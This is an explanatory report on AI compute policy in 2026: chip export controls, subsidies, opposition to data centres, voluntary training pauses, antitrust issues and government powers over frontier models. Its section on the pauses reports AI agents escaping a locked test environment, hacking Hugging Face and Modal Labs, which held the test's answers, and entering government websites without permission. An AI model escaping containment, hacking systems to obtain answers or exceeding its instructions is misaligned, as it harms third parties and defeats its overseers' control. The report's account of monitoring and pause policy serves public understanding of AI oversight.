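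Export controls take effect much faster than new factories, because they govern where existing chips can be sold. Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell their best AI chips to China. The government has loosened and tightened the rules several times, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there in return for a quarter of the revenue. Faisal writes that Washington has tightened controls, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in early December 2026 that people are smuggling computers containing its chips.

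Tighter controls would do little for American supply. If American buyers had got China's 10 per cent of the world's AI compute on top of their own 72, their stock would be about 14 per cent larger. That is seven weeks' growth at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year:

$$\frac{\ln(1 + 10/72)}{\ln 2.6} \approx 0.14 \text{ years}$$

The same transfer would be a disaster for China. Export controls are therefore a way to hold back a rival and do very little to speed up the country that imposes them.

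### Six ways to pay

Private investors already finance most of the build-out, so public money matters mainly when it changes what or where they build. The simplest form is a grant, which the recipient keeps if it meets the conditions. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to pay TSMC up to $6.6 billion for three Arizona fabs, in instalments tied to construction and production milestones. The money came from the $39 billion that Congress appropriated in the CHIPS Act of 2022 to encourage chip manufacturing.

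Tax relief goes to every company that qualifies, without a competition or a yearly vote. Since the 2025 budget law, a chipmaker can claim back 35 per cent of what it invests in a new American plant. That is $7 billion on a $20 billion fab, more than TSMC's whole grant. Under the rule as Congress wrote it in 2025, construction has to begin by the end of 2026, and TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab four weeks before that deadline. States give tax relief too, and Virginia's exemption for data-centre equipment cost the state $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to its legislature's audit commission.

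Governments can lend to companies directly or guarantee their loans, promising to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. The Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion for Three Mile Island in November 2025. In October, it had guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by a subsidiary of American Electric Power that is rebuilding about 5,000 miles of power lines. The department estimated that the cheaper credit would save customers $275 million. The federal budget records only the expected loss on loans and guarantees, so a small appropriation can support a large amount of lending.

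The government can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 it bought about a tenth of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it grant money it had awarded the company but not yet paid. The deal also released Intel from most of the obligations that came with the grants, so the government lost much of its say over what Intel builds and when.

Lastly, the state can promise to buy from AI developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Of these examples, only the defence contracts pay frontier developers directly, and the maximum value of each is less than Anthropic spent on compute every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

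Nobody can say how much TSMC would have built without any subsidy, because Apple, Nvidia and AMD are also competing for its capacity. TSMC had pledged $65 billion when it received its grant, and the pledge has since risen about fourfold without another grant. The tax credit probably helped, and so did the threat of American tariffs on imported chips.

### The main programmes

Governments' programmes differ because they are short of different things. The United States has chips and investors but not enough electricity. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than a third of total American capacity, but cannot freely buy the best chips. The European Union lacks large AI developers of its own. The Gulf states have energy and money but need American permission to import chips.

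The AI Action Plan has three pillars, according to the White House's website on *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan has no budget and works through executive orders, such as the one on permits, and instructions to agencies. It still probably does more for frontier training than any funded American programme, because it removes obstacles for the few companies that do such training.

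Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The programme's goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department provides supercomputers, data from its national laboratories, a shared platform and research awards. Twenty-four organisations signed memorandums of understanding in December 2025 (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*). They include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not Meta. Such memorandums usually don't commit either side to spend money.

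Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help. But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft allows roughly $467.8 million for Genesis work in 2027. By late November Congress had approved neither amount, and the department was running on the previous year's budget under a law that expires on 11 December. An agency can commit only what Congress has given it, so much of the $5 billion is probably existing research money relabelled as Genesis funding. Zhang writes that the programme's director, Darío Gil, disputes reports that the Energy Department's science office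 is diverting research funds to Genesis, but Gil told Wilkinson that the work is "limited by funding".

By late 2026 the department had unveiled the platform and chosen its first projects. In July it announced 278 projects, of which national laboratories lead 87 and universities 168 (TechNews, *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破*, 2026). Other organizations lead the remaining 23. In October it announced $159 million for larger second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). That brought the first year's total to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

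Reports differ on the number of partners. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, counted more than 340 members of the programme's consortium in July, while Wilkinson reports about 40 participating organisations that month and around 70 by November. They may be counting different kinds of membership. Company contributions can be modest. Microsoft is contributing $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years and $20 million in technical support, according to Burt.

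The projects apply AI to areas such as the power grid, biological threats and weapons design. This is mostly science, and the Senate's $467.8 million would cover Anthropic's compute bill for less than five days. Two parts of the programme could help frontier developers, though. Gil's staff are cleaning up large scientific datasets so that AI systems can use them, which may produce valuable training material. The department has also planned a supercomputer called Solstice with Nvidia and Oracle. Its 100,000 Blackwell chips would have about one and a half times the computing power of the 140,000 older chips that could have trained GPT-6 Astra in 100 days. Officials could start with Solstice if they ever wanted to train a frontier model themselves.

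*China.* The central government's third chip fund, founded in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), which its shareholders pay in over several years. An AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025, but some of its money came from the chip fund, so the two figures overlap. In March 2025 officials also announced a venture fund that they hope will attract a trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and several other technologies. Most of this helps chipmakers and young companies. It supports frontier training indirectly, by giving Chinese developers chips to train on when they cannot buy American ones. Local electricity subsidies also provide indirect support. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some provinces had cut power bills by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promotes adoption, and aims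 for AI devices and agents to reach 70 per cent of their potential use by 2027.

*The European Union.* In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Under its proposal, the EU would pay at most 17 per cent of the capital cost, or €3.4 billion, and host countries would pay at least as much. Private investors would provide the rest. A site of that size could train a frontier model if one developer had sole use of it for several months, but the Commission wants companies and scientists across Europe to share it. The EU's smaller "AI factories", built around public supercomputers, mainly serve researchers and start-ups.

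*The United Arab Emirates.* In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the state, is building the first gigawatt for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and the partners planned to open 200 megawatts in 2026. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 equivalent to up to 35,000 advanced Blackwell chips, just over half of what GPT-6 Astra would have needed for a 100-day run. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor, owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. The Emirates therefore support frontier developers more directly than Europe does, although the campus depends on American export licences.

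| Programme | Set aside by law or subscribed | Announced | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Nothing of its own | No total | Frontier build-out |
| Genesis Mission | $150 million for scientific AI in the 2025 budget law, plus existing research budgets | Over $5 billion from agencies, $2.5 billion from companies | Science |
| Chinese state funds | 344 billion yuan for chips, 60 billion for AI (overlapping) | A trillion-yuan venture fund over 20 years | Chipmaking, young companies |
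| EU gigafactories | Up to 17 per cent of capital costs | €20 billion, mostly private | Shared training and research |
| Abu Dhabi campus | No published budget | Five gigawatts | Frontier developers |

### Opposition to data centres

Many people who live near the planned sites oppose them because of noise, water use and, above all, the effect on electricity bills. In PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, utilities pay power stations in advance to be available at peak times. The price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day in the July 2024 auction. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total to data centres, and households pay part of the cost.

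Growing demand can also slow price increases. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that average electricity prices in recent years tended to rise less in states where demand grew, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. Extra demand lowers bills while there is spare capacity but raises them once a grid needs new capacity, as PJM now does.

The companies have responded with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise drawn up by the White House that data centres will cover the costs they create for power generation and the grid. Bernard (2026) observes in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that the pledge makes it politically easier for Republicans in Congress to back some limits on an industry the president supports. Paying for their own power stations is a real concession by the companies, but it does not stop data centres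 from driving up the price of turbines and gas for everyone else.

State legislators are moving faster than Congress. Bernard, who tracks state data-centre bills for an environmental justice group, found that the share offering new or larger incentives fell from 32 per cent to 11 per cent in about a year. By the end of July, states had enacted 47 measures in the 2026 legislatures. Sixteen imposed new rules, nine cut incentives and only two, both from April 2025, increased them. Some bills require a deposit to pay for restoring the site if the owner abandons it, so some legislators are already preparing for the build-out to stop early.

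Others want to halt construction. New York became the first state to suspend new data centres on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted those needing more than 50 megawatts. The suspension lasts up to a year while officials write rules to protect the grid and the environment, according to *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (Associated Press, 2026). *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were seeking connections in the state. Maine's legislature had earlier passed an 18-month pause on sites above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt one redevelopment project.

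Legislators in fourteen states have introduced bills to restrict new data centres. The industry fears that New York's example will embolden Democrats elsewhere, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). Cities and counties may be a bigger problem for the industry. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. These pauses usually last only until officials have written standards, but a company that builds nationwide now has hundreds of local governments to persuade.

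A moratorium on data-centre construction does not pause AI. Developers can keep training with the chips they have, and a site that New York refuses may go to Texas. Unlike other moratoriums, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would use construction as leverage over AI itself. It would halt data-centre construction nationwide until Congress passes comprehensive AI safety laws and protections for workers.

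In September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump repeated his support for rapid construction and said that technology companies would make "massive contributions to communities", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 55 per cent of Americans favoured slowing AI development. Bernard doubts that studies, modest rules and smaller tax breaks will slow construction much. That seems right for any single law, but moratoria in hundreds of counties could together cause a real delay.

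### The measure that saves the most time

For the next few years, faster grid connections would probably save the most time. A site that would otherwise wait seven years could open when its building is ready, after about two, if its owner accepts occasional power cuts or supplies its own power. No other measure could save five years at so many sites, and this one costs taxpayers almost nothing. Five years is a generous estimate, because the seven-year wait comes from one of the most crowded places, and some sites will need new local lines even if their owners agree to these terms. Utilities and state regulators also control much of the decision, and they answer to the same voters who are pressing counties for moratoria.

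Faster federal permitting can save up to two years, but only for the minority of projects that need federal permits. Emergency orders take effect immediately but add no new capacity. Extra public money saves time mainly on projects that private lenders hesitate to fund, such as restarting closed reactors and building long power lines.

Chip subsidies take the longest of these measures to have an effect, but they may matter most around 2030. If electricity is no longer the tightest limit by then, the pace of construction will depend on fabs, packaging plants and memory factories. Companies have to start building these years ahead, often before anyone knows whether developers will still want the chips.

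## Pauses that developers choose

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, and on 30 November Anthropic announced that it would start training its next model late. No government ordered either company to do so.

A voluntary pause has five parts. The trigger is the event or test result that starts the pause, and if it is vague, the company may never begin. The scope is the list of activities that stop. The length can be fixed or open. The condition for resuming is whatever must be true before work restarts, and a vague one lets the company restart whenever it likes. Someone also has to check that the work has stopped and that the condition has been met. Under a fully specified pause, for example, a company whose model breaks into a well-defended network without help would start no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP for at least 60 days, and would restart only after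 an outside team had tried and failed to make the model escape. No pause in 2026 was specified in nearly this much detail.

### The three delays of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed a cybersecurity test in July. During the test, its models got out of a locked environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, held the answers to the test. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from doing any work on its research machines that might run code, according to 第一财经's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度 包括将对最新部署模型的强化学习训练暂停两周* (2026). For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for release.

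OpenAI gave a second reason in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. Early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Part of the halted work had restarted by then, 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Altman said at the time that the delay would affect later models and not the next release, and GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September.

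OpenAI paused again in the week before 28 September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had found agents exceeding their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

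No such incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

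| | OpenAI, July to August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | Agents that entered government websites | No incident; a higher safety standard |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning on the newest models; the largest planned run | Training of the most advanced models; release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Pre-training of the next model; general release of new frontier models |
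| Length | Two weeks, with no end date for the largest run | No end date | At least six weeks |
| Condition for resuming | Safety validation | Confidence in new safeguards | Satisfaction with safety progress |
| Who decides | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What continued | Smaller runs, evaluations, sales | Sales of released models | Other research, sales of existing models |

In all three cases, the company reportedly decides for itself when to resume. Outsiders also don't know how large the postponed runs were, or what the freed chips were used for in the meantime. 刘 quotes online commenters who asked what evidence would let users verify OpenAI's claims. They had some reason to ask, since Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and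 Meta*.

OpenAI did make changes during its pause. Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computation as the work being monitored. Every later run needs this extra computation, which may slow the company more than the two-week pause did.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's other measure is a 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) explains that the wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. The restriction does not seem to cover safety work, so staff could spend the two weeks studying the new model.

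The wait adds a short lag to each round of AI-assisted research, so its effect grows with the number of rounds, while a six-week delay happens only once. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects the wait to slow progress more than the postponed training run will, provided Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over more of the research. The effect also depends heavily on what counts as a new model, because developers produce many intermediate versions during training, and a company could give its researchers a slightly better one every few days without declaring that the frontier had advanced. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and it is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for a law.

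### Triggers in company safety policies

Both companies had written down some triggers in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two main levels of dangerous ability. At "High", the company must have safeguards in place before it releases a model. At "Critical", it also needs them during development, because the model could do harm before release. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Nolan writes that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at this level until it can build better controls, and that several outside experts thought the July break-in might have qualified. OpenAI had not confirmed this by late July, and in August it said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. Because OpenAI runs and interprets the tests itself, it can act before the evidence is clear, as it did here, or put off acting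 by continuing to call the evidence unclear.

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, promised to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, Time magazine reported, and made any future delay depend partly on whether it was ahead of its rivals. The policy still has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had seen current models do.

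That is a cautious reading of the policy, since the company could have waited for the acceleration to become undeniable. But the announcement did not halt any training. When Amodei postponed the next model 20 days later, he said no specific concern had prompted the decision. So far, these thresholds have made it awkward for managers to do nothing, but have left them to choose the response.

### How the calls for a slowdown grew

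On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wanted developers to check on one another so that no "bad actor" could use a slowdown "to jump ahead in secret", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. OpenAI took a different position in its own report, arguing that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of innovation. OpenAI had published its report the day before Anthropic's call, although news coverage presented it as a reply.

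A week after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

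By September, AI company leaders were themselves talking about slowing down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a staff meeting where Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival companies. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Current models do show how AI can go wrong, and he believes another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He worries that in six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

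Amodei's plan has three steps: each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, much as some bank regulators work inside the banks they supervise. A developer can complete only the first step on its own, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google's AI laboratory also backed a slower pace.

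Little of this binds anyone. By early December, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, postponed a training run and adopted the 14-day wait. OpenAI had stopped some training twice and promised to admit evaluators. The rest was endorsement, including the letter, most of the September replies and *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published on 30 November. It calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Supporting such a limit requires nothing of OpenAI until someone enforces one, though lobbying against it later would be embarrassing for the company.

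### Why each company may prefer to continue

The signatories of the July letter say that no company can risk slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side has a choice that is best for itself, but both end up worse off if both make it than if neither does. A small example with invented numbers shows when the term applies.

Companies A and B each decide whether to pause for six months. If only one continues, it takes business worth 5 from the other. If they make the same choice, neither takes business from the other. Each company that continues also raises the risk of a serious accident, which means an expected loss of 3 for A and 3 for B. The table gives A's result first.

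| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| A continues | 2, −8 | −6, −6 |

If B pauses, A gets 0 by pausing and 5 − 3 = 2 by continuing. If B continues, A gets −5 − 3 = −8 by pausing and −6 by continuing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both continue and get −6 each, although they would each have got 0 if both had paused.

The trap exists because the business at stake (5) is worth more to a company than avoiding the accident risk it adds for itself (3). If a company puts that risk at 6 instead, pausing is better for it whatever its rival does. So a chief executive who says the danger is enormous, but continues because others do, must expect either very large commercial losses from stopping or most of the harm to fall on other people. The second is quite likely, since customers and bystanders would suffer most of the damage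 from a serious accident. Companies that consider only their own losses will therefore take too much risk.

Now suppose that a company gains only 2 by continuing alone, perhaps because few customers switch during a short pause, while a company that pauses alone still loses 5. Continuing alone then yields 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than the 0 from a joint pause. Each company wants to pause if the other does, and to continue if the other continues. They only need to trust each other to pause, and embedded evaluators could make that possible by confirming that both have stopped.

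Evaluators are not enough in the original game. A company that knows for certain that its rival has paused can still gain 2 by continuing. A side agreement can remove this temptation with a penalty, such as a deposit that a company loses if it breaks the agreement. If the penalty is *p* and the chance of detection is *q*, both companies do better to pause when

$$q \times p > 2$$

If the penalty is 3 and the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the expected penalty is 1.5, which is too low for the agreement to hold. If evaluators raise the chance of detection to 90 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 2.7 and the agreement holds.

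The companies could also manage without a penalty by renewing the pause in short stretches, with each free to resume for good once the other cheats. Cheating then gains 2 once and costs 6 in every later stretch. If a company values each stretch at a fraction δ of the one before, cheating does not pay as long as

$$2 \le \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Most companies care about next month at least a quarter as much as this one, so the condition is easy to meet. It fails if a company can win permanently in a single period. The fear is that recursive self-improvement would make this possible, so a cooperative arrangement that works today might break down when it matters most.

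OpenAI and Anthropic did pause alone in 2026, which a company in the original game would never do. Their pauses were short and partial, so they risked much less than 5. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to pause, because a second break-in would have hurt it badly. Amodei describes a reward that the example leaves out. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If a good reputation is worth more than 2, pausing alone becomes the better choice. Reputation may be enough to justify a six-week delay, but probably not a year-long one. Two companies that agree on a longer pause still have to worry about a third. By Amodei's estimate, only a few months usually separate the American developers from one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve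 months.

### Antitrust law

The side agreement in the example would be risky for American companies to sign. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products looks very much like one. A good motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court ruled that companies cannot defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled, so regulators have good reason to be suspicious when an industry agrees to slow a technology down.

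A company that pauses on its own breaks no antitrust law, even if it hopes others will follow. It may also join rivals in asking the government for regulation, because the courts generally protect lobbying. This probably helps explain why the July letter is addressed to Washington. Talks between companies about how long to delay, or how large a model to train, carry much more antitrust risk. Even shared evaluators could create such a risk if they told one company about another's plans.

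Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that the subscribers treat the company leaders' public support for slowing down as evidence of an illegal agreement. Similar public statements alone rarely prove an agreement, and the companies were still releasing models. But a case like this can take years and force companies to hand over internal messages, and American law triples the damages if the plaintiffs win. A cautious company lawyer would probably advise executives to stop discussing a slowdown with each other.

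Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one before working on safety. That applies to steps OpenAI can take alone, such as admitting evaluators or stopping its own training, but a binding joint limit could raise antitrust issues. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

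Companies can already get guidance by describing a planned agreement to the Justice Department, which replies with a letter saying whether it intends to challenge the agreement. Such a letter would probably be enough for sharing safety tests and incident reports. But it would not stop subscribers from suing, so companies that wanted to agree on a limit to training would need a law from Congress or an order from a regulator with the power to impose that limit. The experts' reluctance is understandable, since an exemption broad enough to cover the pace of development could also cover prices and release dates.

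### Whether a pause serves the leaders

Critics suspect that companies cite safety to justify pauses that already suit them. Some of the commenters quoted by 刘 thought OpenAI's August pause might be marketing, or that "paused for safety" could become the standard excuse for training runs that go badly. Siddiqui points to a shortage of computing power. When Altman suggested a joint pause, OpenAI had just stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it lacked capacity. Chips that are not training a model can serve customers, so a pause would have eased the shortage.

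Anthropic has its own conflicts of interest. It called for a pause mechanism in June while preparing to sell shares, and postponed its next model eleven days after the shares began trading. The share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. A newly listed stock can jump for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can set an example on safety, and that this draws other companies into the same race. He judges that it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

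The companies' best reply is that pausing alone gives rivals time to catch up. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a competitor that keeps working, a full stop of six weeks would erase about half its lead. Anthropic has not stopped fully, so it will lose less. OpenAI had even less reason to want a delay in August. According to 刘, it earned $6.7 billion in the second quarter, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and its investors were unhappy with its growth. OpenAI also postponed its stock-market debut until after 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News.

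This reply is much weaker for a joint pause. A limit on everyone's training would protect Anthropic's lead and stop OpenAI from falling further behind, and both would save money on the next model while still selling the current one. Smaller developers would lose their chance to catch up, and customers would wait longer for better models. The subscribers' complaint is therefore reasonable as economics, even if it fails in court. But a joint pause can be profitable for the companies and still be necessary, since the profit isn't evidence of how dangerous the next model is.

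OpenAI and Anthropic could settle some of this by letting the outside evaluators embedded with them publish the test results that led to each pause and a record of any work run on the idled chips during it.

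## Government powers to stop AI development or to keep it going

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training in 2026 on their own terms and could restart whenever they liked. A government that wanted to enforce a pause or prevent one would need legal power over them. Governments have far more power over finished models than over training. The European Commission can take a model off the European market, and in June the US Commerce Department cut off access to two models worldwide with one letter. Neither has a clear power to halt a training run, and there is no public record of any government ordering one to continue.

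### Taking a model off the European market

The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". GPT-6 Astra was trained with about 94 times that amount. Since August 2025, companies that bring such models to the European market have had to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the parameters from theft and report serious incidents.

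The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or make the company withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's sales continued for a year at their rate in the second quarter of 2026, they would total about $46 billion, and its maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion.

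The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer in California could therefore keep training its next model after losing the right to sell its current one in Europe. It is unclear where the exemption ends, though, because in its guidelines the Commission treats a model's life cycle as starting with its large pre-training run, and expects a company that plans to sell in Europe to manage risks from then on.

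A case may soon test this. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the research exemption covers such tests. Even if the Commission wins that argument, its sanctions are fines and the loss of European customers, which might persuade a company to stop training but would not legally require it to.

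### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

The main American measure is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A developer that declines faces no penalty, and the order gives officials no power to hold back a model that does badly.

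Trump had cancelled a stricter version of the order in May. It asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with the shorter window and with keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. The White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models and called such oversight "government overreach", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The framework was still secret in early October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026), so outsiders could not tell what developers had agreed to.

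The order is narrower than Defense One's description of it as forbidding agencies to require licences for AI models. Its section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing scheme, but another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the concern was about one narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking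 the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

Export law lets the government act this quickly. It treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, and officials can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies in court. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticises the government for improvising against a developer, using legally doubtful powers and no due process, and wants Congress to legislate. Anthropic itself says the government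 should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that Congress sets out in law.

The June directive stopped people from using two models but did not restrict training. A similar order covering an unfinished model might force a company to stop training it, even if no official required it to, because frontier developers employ many foreign researchers who could no longer work on the model. Nobody has tried this, and a court might object to such an obvious workaround. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A developer that could do so reliably might be able to keep serving its American customers under a future order.

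### Bills that would go further

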